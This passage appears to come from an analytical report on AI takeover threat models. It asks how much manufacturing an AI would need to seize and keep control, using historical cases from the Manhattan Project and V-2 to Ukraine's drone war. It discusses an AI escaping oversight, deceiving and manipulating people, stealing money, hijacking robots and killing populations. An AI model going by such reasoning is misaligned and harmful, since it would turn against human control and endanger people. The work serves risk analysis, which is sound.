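The AI is free of the deadline only once it has control. Until then, people may discover its plans, governments may attack it and other developers may build rivals. The difficulty of killing everyone is weak evidence of how hard or easy this earlier stage would be.

The Observatory's historical example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, then surrendered, so Germany gained control with about one death in the bombing for every 8,000 inhabitants. But this ratio doesn't measure what Germany had to build. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion by an army and air force that had taken years to equip. Germany had also threatened to bomb Utrecht, and the Dutch had good reason to believe the threat. Few people may die in a conquest because the attacker has produced so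 many weapons.

German control was also temporary. The Dutch government continued its work from London, and the last German forces in the Netherlands surrendered to the Allies five years after the invasion. An AI that subdued one country while others kept their armies and factories could lose control in the same way. The example supports the claim that an attacker can gain control without killing most people, but not that it can do so with few resources or keep what it has gained.

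The Observatory also suggests that an AI might gain power without weapons, by manipulating what people read and believe, or by stealing money from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hiring people to do whatever it needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists abilities that could let an AI escape human control, including planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and copying itself. The list does not include manufacturing, but it is not meant to be complete.

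However, an AI that nobody can switch off may still command very little. The philosopher Adam Bales makes a related distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, where he asks what has to be true for AI's gain in power to lead to people's loss of it. An AI that hid on stolen servers and earned money, for example, would gain power while governments kept nearly all of theirs.

Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study, has since worked with another RAND researcher, Benjamin Boudreaux, on how people might lose power without any attack. They started from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and added AI systems to the groups. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes three ways this could reduce human control. Organisations might automate people out of decisions, AI systems might in effect become voting members, or they might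 choose which options people see. No one would have to manufacture anything except computers, which people would buy because they found AI useful.

Boudreaux argues that people might not regain control because the AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. This makes a permanent loss of control without violence easier to imagine, but the model gives no probability for it.

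It also leaves open how an AI would get from control to extinction. People might put up with AI in every institution because removing it would cost too much, but they would judge that cost very differently if the AI began to kill them, and might shut down data centres at enormous expense. An AI that had gained its position because it was convenient would need some other way to hold it, such as weapons, loyal human forces or the ability to hide the killing.

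Some of that force might already be in use. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single hack or software update could give an attacker, possibly an AI, control of millions of robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. They describe an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which hijacked machines carry explosives to fuel tanks and block the roads and railways, which would disrupt a third of American container shipping capacity.

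The AI would not have to build any of these machines. But wrecking a port is much easier than governing a country, and after the attack everyone else would know to disconnect their robots. Vermeer and colleagues also note that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained people to restore services. An AI that relied on the same power and supplies would be harmed too.

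### Keeping the machines running meanwhile

As in AI 2027 and the Sable story, an AI in power could rely on human workers until it had machines to replace them. This dependence limits how many people it could kill with low technology. It might use one part of the population to kill another, but it would still need the people who were left. Unless it did not care about its own survival, it would need replacement machines before killing the rest. Even an AI that cared only about extinction would have to keep running until it had found the last isolated groups.

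Permanent control would give it time to build those machines slowly. Suppose it started with a million robots and needed a billion, which is about ten doublings. This would take ten years if the number doubled every year, or 50 if it doubled every five years. The slower rate would probably be too slow for an AI at war with an industrial rival, but an AI with no rivals could wait, and poor yields would do it little harm as long as materials lasted.

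The slower plan is safe for the AI only if its control is permanent. If people had a 2% chance of regaining control each year, the AI would have an 82% chance of keeping it for ten years, but only a 36% chance for 50. Calling the situation a takeover assumes that this risk is zero, but an AI in power might have no way to be sure of that. It would then have good reason to build its replacements for human workers quickly, even if nobody seemed able to stop it.

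## The atomic bomb and the V-2: two costly wartime weapons with opposite results

The takeover scenarios and the RAND study rely on estimates about attacks that have never happened. The Second World War provides real figures for two new weapons whose makers accepted enormous waste. The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan and killed well over 100,000 people. Germany fired about 3,000 V-2s, the first long-range ballistic missiles, and killed about 5,000 people without changing the course of the war.

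### What the first three bombs cost

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb with British and Canadian help, spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein reports that about 80% of the money went on the plants that made the uranium and plutonium, and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. He argues that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of science.

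The Manhattan Project's workforce grew from almost nobody in 1942 to a peak of 125,310 in June 1944. Because people constantly left and had to be replaced, many more worked on the bomb in total. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates about half a million by August 1945, or one in every 250 Americans.

Popular accounts often exaggerate the project's use of electricity. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who managed the district, wrote that the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked this against the records. In August 1945 Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.9% of the roughly 22,700 million the country generated each month. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the regional supplier's output. Even so, by that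 month one Oak Ridge plant, Y-12, had used about 100 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb released.

The bomb was expensive partly because the project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once. In May 1942 a review found no front runner among them and, according to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, recommended pushing all of them towards full production as fast as possible. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Breakthroughs* (2014) attributes this to the ready availability of money and the possibility that the outcome of the war might depend on the result. General Leslie Groves, who took charge that September, soon dropped one method but built plants for several others. One group of plants cost $27 million and made a backup material that the project hardly used during the war.

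Backing several methods at once makes sense as insurance against missing a deadline, though a firm with competitors would call it waste. Suppose each of three methods independently has a 50% chance of working in time. Backing all three instead of one costs about three times as much and raises the chance that at least one works to 87.5%.

The Hiroshima bomb was wasteful too. Gizmodo's *Less than two percent of the Hiroshima bomb's uranium actually detonated* takes its figure from the writer Eric Schlosser. "Detonated" here means fissioned, or split and released energy. In July 1945 Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, suggested using the same uranium to make several bombs. Groves refused, Wellerstein explains, because he wanted the first bomb ready as soon as possible. The project wasted material, money and labour, but this differs from low yield or crude output, since every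 bomb worked and none was weak.

Wellerstein (2020) reports in *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs on Japan?* that by July 1945 the plants had produced enough material for three bombs and almost enough for a fourth. The United States tested one bomb in New Mexico and dropped the other two on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Groves (1945) wrote in a memo of 10 August that he expected the next to be ready for use after 17 or 18 August. At that time the plants could supply just under three and a half bombs a month. Groves had forecast in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945* that the rate would reach seven in December.

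The United States could have saved little money by aiming for only a few bombs. Monthly accounts that the historian Stan Norris posted under Wellerstein's article on the workforce add up to about $1.7 billion by the end of July 1945, or roughly $570 million for each of the first three bombs. In July the project spent $47 million. If it had continued at that rate and made three bombs a month, each new bomb would have cost about $15 million. The comparison is rough, because the July spending also paid for research and construction, but most of the money clearly went toward becoming able to make any bombs at all. A smaller plant would have been cheaper, but it would have taken longer to make the same three bombs.

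### The V-2 and the Me 262

Germany built about 6,000 V-2s, including test models, and launched about half at enemy targets, mostly in London and Antwerp. Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"*, writes that each V-2 cost at least ten times as much as a V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that Germany launched 22,000 times. Many V-2s failed in flight or exploded in the countryside. The rest were so inaccurate that crews could aim only at a large urban area.

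Better reliability would not have rescued the programme. A V-2 carried about a ton of explosive, so 3,000 perfect rockets would have delivered 3,000 tons. The United States planned to drop 100,000 tons of bombs a month on Japan by the end of 1945, according to a planning document from that year quoted in Infospigot's *1945 Again*. At that rate, American bombers would have matched the tonnage of the entire V-2 campaign in less than a day. Neufeld called the V-2 "an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a one-ton bomb" in an interview for the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019). He added that the Allies had learned to kill several times as many people in one night as the V-2 killed in seven months.

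Hitler had noticed the problem in 1941, when he told the rocket's designer, Wernher von Braun, that the V-2 was only an artillery shell with a longer range and that the army would need hundreds of thousands of them, not thousands. Von Braun agreed, but the army never came close to that number. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who analysed bomber losses for the Royal Air Force during the war, describes the meeting in The New York Review of Books.

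Dyson estimates that each V-2 used at least as much skilled labour and material as a modern fighter aircraft, and that with five times as many fighters Germany could have stopped the Allied bombers. On his estimate, Germany gave up at least 6,000 fighters to build its rockets. Fighters would also have needed pilots and fuel, which were scarce by late 1944, so the real loss was probably smaller. As German industry learned to make the rocket more cheaply, its price fell from 100,000 Reichsmarks in January 1944 to 50,000 in March 1945, but the V-2 had so little effect that the saving made no difference to the war.

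Many of the people killed by the V-2 programme were prisoners. After British bombers hit the rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, Germany moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen, which concentration camp prisoners had to extend and live in. Neufeld (2020), in *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 deaths there to the V-2, about twice as many as the rocket killed in its attacks. Of the 60,000 people sent to the whole camp system around the tunnels, 20,000 to 25,000 died, many of them while digging other factories that Germany never finished. V-2 work elsewhere may have killed up to 10,000 more, but nobody has attempted a full count. The death rate fell in the spring of 1944, partly because the tunnelling had ended and partly because production required better work from the prisoners.

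The Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to see combat, was faster than any propeller-driven opponent, but Neufeld writes that its engines needed an overhaul every few flight hours or they would fail catastrophically. If an engine lasted ten hours and the aircraft flew for one hour a day, mechanics would have to replace or overhaul both engines three times a month. Germany built about 1,430 Me 262s, which needed fewer than 3,000 engines at any one time, but it built about 8,000 engines of that type. Some of the extra engines went into other aircraft, but the Me 262s still needed a steady supply of engines to keep flying.

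The Me 262's engines were, strictly speaking, crude output, but the plane was still a better weapon than the V-2. It was vulnerable when landing, however, and the Allies had enough fighters to wait for it near its airfields.

### Effect per unit

Effect per unit is how much each working unit contributes to what its owner wants to achieve. If the owner needs a total effect *G*, each working unit contributes *e*, and the yield is *Y*, the factory has to start

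*N* = *G* ÷ (*e* × *Y*)

units. Yield and effect per unit have the same place in the formula, but they vary over very different ranges. Raising yield from 20% to 90% makes each unit started four and a half times as useful. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with about 15,000 times the force of a V-2 warhead.

| | Atomic bomb | V-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units used in attacks | 2 | About 3,000 |
| Explosive force of each | 15,000 to 20,000 tons | About 1 ton |
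| Explosive force in total | About 35,000 tons | At most 3,000 tons |
| People killed per unit | Tens of thousands | Fewer than two |

Explosive force is an imperfect measure of a weapon's effect. One large explosion wastes much of its energy on a small central area, so 15,000 one-ton bombs spread evenly over a region would destroy far more than one 15,000-ton bomb. This makes the atomic bomb's advantage in destruction smaller than the table suggests. But nobody could spread V-2s evenly over a target, and the atomic bombs also killed with fire and radiation. The gap in deaths is even wider than the gap in explosive force.

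A weapon's effect per unit also depends on the opponent. The V-2 travelled faster than sound and no defence of the time could shoot it down, but this partly helped the Allies because they diverted fewer resources to stopping it. The cheaper, slower V-1 forced Britain to reorganise its anti-aircraft defences. Cheap weapons can therefore work by exhausting the defender, as drones have in Ukraine, but they have to arrive in large numbers.

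Reliability matters more when there are only a few powerful weapons. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)*, notes that the scientists at Los Alamos thought a bomb quite likely to fail, and that three successes are a very small sample. If each bomb had a 20% chance of failing, there was only a 64% chance that both bombs used on Japan would work. A plan that depends on two bombs fails if either one does, while an army that fires thousands of rockets can count on roughly the average result. An AI with a few decisive weapons could therefore tolerate wasteful production much more easily than a high chance that the weapons would fail when used.

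### The industry behind a few bombs

The atomic bomb supports the low-production view less strongly than it first appears to. A wasteful programme made a handful of weapons, and the war was over within days of their use. But the programme spent about $28 billion in today's money and used hundreds of sites. This spending was less than 1% of the American war budget only because the American economy was the largest in the world. The same project would have been a far heavier burden for a smaller country.

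The atomic bombs also depended on mass-produced weapons, and would have been far less useful to a country that could not get a bomber to its target. The United States delivered them with the B-29, a bomber it built by the thousands. In the discussion under his article on costs, Wellerstein estimates that producing the B-29 cost about $2.5 billion, more than the bomb itself. The bombers flew from Tinian, a Pacific island that American forces had captured in 1944 and turned into the largest air base of the war. By August 1945 single B-29s could fly over Japanese cities every day to check the weather, because years of fighting with mass-produced ships and aircraft, some of them from converted car plants, had worn down Japan's defences.

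No one attacked the American bomb plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford in Washington State, which were thousands of miles from any enemy bomber. Germany never began an industrial programme for a bomb, and Neufeld thinks it very unlikely that it could have built the enormous plants under Allied bombing, even with a working design. An AI's plants might also be exposed to attack unless it kept them secret.

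The Manhattan Project gives some support to the idea that an AI could hide such work. Most of its half a million workers did not know what they were making, much like the unwitting workers in Karnofsky's scenario. But the government they worked for could investigate job applicants, censor newspapers and cite the war to explain almost any secret site, and Soviet spies still learned a great deal about the bomb. An AI without a government's help would find it harder to keep the work secret, especially now that commercial satellites photograph large building sites.

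The Allies began the atomic bomb project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered two months before the test in New Mexico. Japan was still fighting, so the United States used the bomb there instead. A delay of a few months might matter much more for an AI with a rival.

These requirements weaken the low-production view less if an AI can take over a state's aircraft and industry, but the AI would then face the difficulty of gaining control of them.

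### What the two bombs achieved

Japan announced its surrender five days after the bombing of Nagasaki, but historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to that decision. The Soviet Union had declared war on Japan and invaded Manchuria during the same week. Wellerstein thinks the bombs, the Soviet attack and disputes within the Japanese government all probably contributed, and that their effects are very hard to separate.

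The historian Sadao Asada emphasises the "twin shocks" of the bombs and the Soviet attack. Japan's leaders had been divided between those who wanted to end the war and those who hoped to inflict unacceptable losses on an American invasion. In Asada's account, as Wellerstein summarises it, the shocks allowed the first group to break the deadlock. The Soviet attack mattered more strategically, but the bombs were more surprising and gave the army a way to save face, because it could claim there was no defence against such a weapon.

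In the discussion under Wellerstein's article, Ward Wilson, who writes on nuclear weapons, disputed the bombs' importance. American bombers had attacked 68 Japanese cities that summer, and the worst raid, on Tokyo in March, had used ordinary firebombs and killed more people than the bomb at Nagasaki. Wilson asked why, if destroying cities could make Japan surrender, it had not already done so. By his count, only nine large cities had escaped bombing. Three were out of range and the US secretary of war had ruled out Kyoto, which left five possible targets.

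Wilson's count is a good argument that further bombs would have destroyed less and less of value. It is a weaker argument that the first two made little difference, because leaders used to firebombing might still have been shocked that a single aircraft could do the same damage. If Asada is right, each bomb had a political effect beyond its physical damage. On Wilson's view, each had about the same effect as one more large air raid, and the case provides little evidence on whether a few weapons can decide a war.

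American planners did not know how many bombs it would take to make Japan surrender. Groves thought that Japan might surrender only after a third or fourth bomb, and officials generally expected to have to invade as well. In a telephone call on 13 August, transcribed in Wellerstein's article, two officers discussed whether to drop each new bomb as it arrived or save several to support the landings. They expected to have as many as seven by the end of October. Their uncertainty is a reason to build a production line even if two bombs might be enough. An AI planning to force a surrender would face the same problem, because it could not be sure how many attacks its opponents would endure.

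The prospect of more bombs may also have increased the effect of the first two. President Truman threatened further attacks, and Wellerstein shows that he meant it. Only hours before news of the surrender reached him, Truman said to a visiting British diplomat that he now saw no choice except to use a third bomb. It is hard to know how many more bombs the Japanese leaders expected. A country with only two bombs might have obtained the same surrender by bluffing, but it would have had none left if the bluff failed.

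### From a few bombs to many

After the war, the United States no longer needed to produce its first bombs regardless of cost. Under a plan approved in late August 1945, Groves closed one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants on 9 September and put part of another, Y-12, on standby, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project*. About 10,000 workers lost their jobs that month. A Department of Energy history of the site records that managers cited "Efficiency and Economy of Operations" when they made further cuts at Y-12.

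Y-12 made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but it was extremely expensive to run. It employed over 22,000 people, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Running it cost $177 million through the end of 1945, compared with $54 million for K-25, a newer Oak Ridge plant that used a different method, although Y-12 had also been running for longer. By February 1946, according to the Department of Energy's *Still more radical changes at Y-12*, K-25 and its extension were working so well that they seemed able to take over all of Y-12's work. Nearly all of Y-12's uranium machines shut down that December. The Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge picking up momentum* describes K-25 as the main source of bomb uranium by 1948, with an expansion planned.

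The wasteful plant was valuable because it was ready in time. Once the United States wanted a growing stockpile, it had good reason to replace the plant, because every additional bomb would incur the same costs again. An AI might likewise start with whatever method worked soonest, but it would need a more efficient one if it then had to compete with a rival for years.

Having a few bombs did not give the United States control over its main rival. Bomb production fell in the confusion after the war and, according to Wellerstein, did not pick up again until about 1948. The Soviet Union kept its enormous army and put hundreds of thousands of people to work on its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. The United States never seriously tried to use its four-year monopoly to stop the Soviet project, so nobody knows whether a more ruthless owner could have stopped it with so few weapons. That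 owner would have had to threaten or attack a country that was much larger than Japan, had an undefeated army, and had most of its cities beyond the range of bombers based in America.

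## Drones in the war in Ukraine: crude weapons in very large numbers

The atomic bomb was an extremely powerful weapon that existed in tiny numbers. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have come to rely on crude weapons in very large numbers, including first-person-view (FPV) drones. An FPV is a small aircraft, usually with four propellers, that carries an explosive charge. Its pilot wears goggles showing live video from the drone's camera and flies it into the target, so an attack drone normally makes only one flight. It weighs a few pounds and has a range of 10 to 30 kilometres, according to Vernon's *Fighting for Survival*.

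### From workshops to millions a year

Hobbyists raced similar first-person-view (FPV) drones before the war, and online shops sold the motors, circuit boards, cameras and batteries. Ukrainian volunteers and small firms assembled these parts by hand on light frames, so they could start production with workbenches and soldering irons. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, counts seven companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and more than 500 making 4.5 million FPVs a year in 2025. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, use the case as evidence that drone output can climb before anyone builds a large factory, since FPV production started in artisan workshops and passed two million a year.

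| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 1.5 million FPVs | About 1.5 million drones of all types |
| 2025 | About 4.5 million FPVs | A little over 4 million FPVs |
| 2026 | 7 to 9 million FPVs | Over 7 million FPVs planned |

Almost all these figures come from governments or soldiers fighting the war. The Ukrainian figure for 2024 is the number the defence ministry said it had bought, and the Russian figure is a claim by President Vladimir Putin. Ukraine's ministry also planned to buy about 4.5 million FPVs in 2025, so Molloy's figure may describe a plan or a capacity rather than finished drones.

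Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave the high Ukrainian estimate for 2026, eight to nine million FPVs, in an interview covered in РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. Geekweek Interia's *Wyprzedzili w produkcji USA i kraje NATO. Zbudują 7 mln latających zabójców* reports a Ukrainian plan to make seven million. President Volodymyr Zelensky's figure of ten million a year, in Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026), covers drones of every type. The Russian numbers are Ukrainian estimates of what Russia intends to make, which РБК-Україна puts at three million more than in 2025.

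Drone deliveries to the Ukrainian defence ministry's procurement agency probably grew faster than total output. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025. But army units and charities also buy drones, so part of that rise may only reflect a change in who pays. The other figures fit better with output roughly doubling in a year.

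### What one hit takes

Jakub Jajcay, who volunteered for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, kept track of its results and reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that 43% of the team's flights hit the intended target and exploded. The rate fell to between 20 and 30% when he included missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence institute, wrote in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets.

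An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars. *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) gives a price of $400 for one model. If each drone costs *c* and has a probability *h* of hitting, one hit takes 1/*h* drones and costs *c*/*h* on average. A commander who wants to be 90% sure of at least one hit needs more drones, because several in a row may miss. The number needed is the smallest *n* for which (1 − *h*)^*n* is at most 0.1.

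| Drone | Success rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit | Drones for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV, Jajcay's flights | 43% | 2.3 | $930 | 5 |
| FPV, RUSI's worst case | 20% | 5 | $2,000 | 11 |
| Ukrainian long-range drone | 10% | 10 | $200,000–800,000 | 22 |

The last row uses another RUSI finding, reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, that Ukraine's long-range drones cost $20,000 to $80,000 each and about one in ten reaches its target. Against a heavily defended target, Ukraine may launch more than 100 drones along one line of approach to exhaust the defences before it sends missiles or larger drones.

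These calculations treat every flight as independent, but a jammer can bring down a whole group, and sending more of the same drone then achieves nothing. The calculations also leave out the crew's wages and the reconnaissance drones that find the target.

Most of the misses do not count as low production yield. A drone that works until a jammer cuts its signal, for example, was made properly even though it missed. Vernon lists production defects among the things that determine how well FPVs perform, along with the pilot's skill, communications and the reliability of the control link, so better factories would prevent only some of the failures.

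A hit may also damage a vehicle without destroying it, and Jajcay complained that his team often attacked targets that other weapons had already struck. Monthly totals give a better idea of what the whole effort costs. In September 2026, Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded. Drones caused 32,739 of these casualties, or about 70%, according to Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*. At Firsov's rate of output, Ukraine was making between 670,000 and 750,000 FPVs a month. That is 20 to 23 for each casualty caused by drones, or $8,000 to $9,200 at $400 a drone.

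The number of FPVs per casualty is several times the number needed for a hit. Many FPVs attack vehicles, guns and buildings, others go to training or into storage, and several may chase the same soldier. Other kinds of drone caused some of the casualties, so the number of FPVs for each casualty caused by an FPV may be even higher.

The casualty count is uncertain. The ministry says that a video records every strike and that Brave1, a government agency for military technology, verifies it. Units earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on more drones and equipment. This gives them a reason to film everything, but also to report a lightly wounded man as a serious casualty, and video is rarely enough to determine how badly someone is hurt.

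Other evidence supports a share of this size. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, reported that FPV attacks had caused 70% of the injuries at one Ukrainian medical facility near Pokrovsk. The facility was in one of the hardest-fought sectors, and its figures exclude soldiers who died before reaching it. For equipment, Watling and Reynolds attributed 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems to small drones. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) gives a higher figure from the former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, but it is a share of strikes, including those that killed no one and destroyed nothing.

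### The factories behind the workshops

A person with a soldering iron can assemble a drone only because others have made the parts. A motor needs strong magnets and finely wound wire, a battery needs lithium cells, and a flight controller needs chips. Large factories, mostly in China, produce all of these. Ukraine assembled drones without purpose-built factories, but assembly is the last and easiest step of production, and Ukraine relied on the world's largest electronics industry for the rest.

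China has restricted this supply several times. It introduced export controls on some drones and components in September 2023 and extended them a year later. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American company that had supplied reconnaissance drones to Ukraine. Skydio lost its source of batteries, had to ration them to one per drone, and did not expect a new supplier until the following spring. In December 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese manufacturers were limiting sales of motors, batteries and flight controllers to buyers in Europe and the United States.

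Skydio's shortage shows how one missing part can hold up an otherwise finished product. Yet Ukrainian FPV output about tripled between 2024 and 2025. Buyers could go through intermediaries in other countries, and Ukrainian firms began to make more components themselves. One of them, Vyriy Drone, delivered 1,000 FPVs in March 2025 that it described as entirely Ukrainian. That was less than two hours of national output at that year's rate of 4.5 million drones. A motor wound in Ukraine may also still contain Chinese magnets.

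The restrictions made parts harder to get, but they were partial and left time to adjust, so they do not show what would happen if supply stopped completely. An AI that had openly attacked people could expect a much stricter embargo, because hardly any government would want to keep selling to it. Before attacking openly, it could buy parts as an ordinary customer, as Ukrainian volunteers did, and store them.

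A stockpile of finished FPVs would be less useful than one of parts, because a drone that worked in spring may fail in autumn. The two armies keep changing their radio frequencies and jammers, and both now fly some drones on a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them and cannot be jammed. An FPV also destroys itself when it succeeds, so an army has to replace its whole fleet continually. In the earlier calculation about machines that wear out, an FPV's lifetime is one flight, and the number of attacks an army can make each month soon falls to the number of drones it receives.

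### Russia's Geran

Russia builds its long-range attack drone, the Geran-2, very differently. It is a version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a propeller aircraft with a small petrol engine and a warhead of about 50 kilograms. It flies to coordinates set before launch and can hit cities more than 1,000 kilometres away. Russia began firing Iranian-made Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022 and then arranged to produce them at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan.

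The Washington Post described leaked plans for the plant in August 2023. In the first stage, Russian workers would reassemble drones that Iran had sent in pieces. In the second stage, they would make the airframes and fit imported engines and electronics. In the third, they would make most of the drone with little Iranian help. The goal was 6,000 drones by the summer of 2025.

CNN reported in August 2025 that Alabuga had finished this order about a year early and was making more than 5,500 drones a month. The monthly figure came from Ukrainian military intelligence and probably includes cheap decoys. Other Ukrainian estimates that year put production of the armed version alone at around 2,700 a month. CNN's sources also said that the price per drone had fallen from $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000, and that about 90% of the production stages now took place in Russia. That share counts stages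 rather than parts, and Russia still imported engines and electronics, many of them from China.

Russia expanded production in the ordinary industrial way, with a dedicated site, foreign instructors and a product that changed little at first. It reached large volumes in roughly two years, even though much of the workforce was made up of students and young women recruited from Africa, who had never built aircraft. Buying a complete design and starting from kits let Russia learn one step at a time. An AI that commandeered a foreign design might do the same, as long as its supplier kept sending the difficult parts.

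Ukraine attacked the zone with its own long-range drones from April 2024, but output kept rising. The V-2 also became cheaper as German industry learned to make it, but Germany never had enough of them for the saving to matter. The Geran's lower price let Russia launch hundreds in a night and force Ukraine to use up its air-defence missiles.

Ukraine has since responded with cheap drones of its own. Powers cites a charity, the Prytula Foundation, which pays less than $2,000 each for interceptor drones that can bring down Gerans. Even if it took ten interceptors to down one Geran, they would cost less than $20,000, well below the Geran's price. Ukraine also makes an average of 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

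### Crude output and small output

Drones have changed how both armies fight. They can now find and kill almost anything that moves in a strip of land that reaches 20 kilometres in places, according to a Ukrainian military spokesman quoted by Rushton, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Firsov reports that Russian attacks once involved 30 to 50 men and now involve two to four. Chiu describes a $400 drone that destroyed a $19 million helicopter, the price of 47,500 such drones. That was a rare success, and drones that miss don't make headlines.

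Ukraine's use of crude drones is good evidence for one part of the low-production view, the claim that an attacker can do without refined products, but poor evidence that an attacker needs only a few products. In the formula from the previous section, *N* = *G* ÷ (*e* × *Y*), a crude weapon has a small effect *e*, so its owner has to start more units to achieve the same goal. Ukraine gets by with weak and unreliable drones because it makes about 23,000 FPVs a day.

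Small numbers of crude drones have worked in surprise attacks. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 FPV drones from lorries it had smuggled close to Russian air bases. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which about ten were destroyed. At $400 each, the drones would have cost less than $50,000. By the American estimate, Ukraine launched about six drones for each aircraft hit.

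The operation also took 18 months to prepare, and Russia could move its aircraft and search lorries afterwards. It resembles the coup scenarios more than the front line. A workshop's output might be enough for an AI to win in one surprise attack on a few important targets. If the attack wasn't decisive, the AI's opponents would know what to look for, and its needs would soon be closer to those of Ukraine's army.

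The war in Ukraine has not ended in such a settlement. In early December 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, called the war "virtually a strategic stalemate" (Culverwell, 2026, *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*). Talks in Abu Dhabi in November ended without a breakthrough, and Fenbert (2026), in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, reports that the parties had set no date for another round.

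The front line has barely moved. The Institute for the Study of War estimated that Russia took or consolidated about 140 square kilometres in October and lost about 167 (Первак, *Війська РФ втрачають позиції на полі бою другий місяць поспіль*). In November, Russia had a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres, according to *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026), while Ukraine's General Staff estimated 68,104 Russian casualties.

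Baker concludes in *Drones haven’t won the fight in Ukraine* that drones have reshaped the war without deciding it. Baker also reports that defence experts think both armies use so many drones to make up for other weaknesses. Ukraine, for example, has often been short of artillery shells and infantry. On this view, an army with enough aircraft and artillery would fight differently.

Another possible cause of the stalemate is that both sides have drones. Their output of FPVs has grown at similar rates from similar levels, and each side quickly copies what works for the other. Even a one-year lead would have given one side only about twice its rival's output in 2026. The war therefore provides little evidence of what several million drones could do to an opponent who had none. It does suggest that a lead in simple weapons is hard to keep, since a rival with access to the same parts can build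 them at a workbench and catch up. This favours the mass-production view in any long conflict, where the outcome depends on who can make more and adapt sooner.

### Are swarms still limited by production?

A chapter on military AI by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke uses an argument about production to assess whether swarms of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, could cause a global catastrophe. It defines such a catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions, within a period of minutes to several years. The chapter dates from about 2022, since it discusses that year's invasion of Ukraine as recent and uses market figures from 2019 and 2020.

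In their chapter, Maas and colleagues give cost as their first reason for doubt. They use an estimate from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who supposed that a tiny armed drone might cost $100 and succeed half the time. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones costing $20 million, which Aguirre doubled to $40 million to cover delivery. Maas and colleagues compare this total with the price of nuclear weapons, such as $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb, and find that swarms are somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction.

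Maas and colleagues also considered supply. According to a 2019 forecast, the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought around five million drones in 2020, and analysts expected them to buy 9.6 million a year by 2030. Maas and colleagues accepted that a catastrophe might become possible if all commercial production went into weapons, or if governments came to see swarms as decisive and raised output, but they thought neither was likely in the near term.

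Governments have since raised output enormously. Ukraine now makes 2,000 FPVs in about two hours, although the 2019 forecast was for much larger aircraft. If Russia meets its plan, the two countries will together make at least 15 million FPVs in 2026, well above the number of drones analysts expected consumers worldwide to buy in 2030. At Aguirre's success rate and a price of $400 per drone, killing a million people would take two million drones and cost $1.6 billion, including delivery. At the much worse rate of 20 to 23 FPVs per casualty, a million casualties would take at least 20 million drones, more than a year of both countries' combined production. A million deaths would take even more, because many casualties survive. Limits on drone production are therefore no longer a good reason to rule out the danger.

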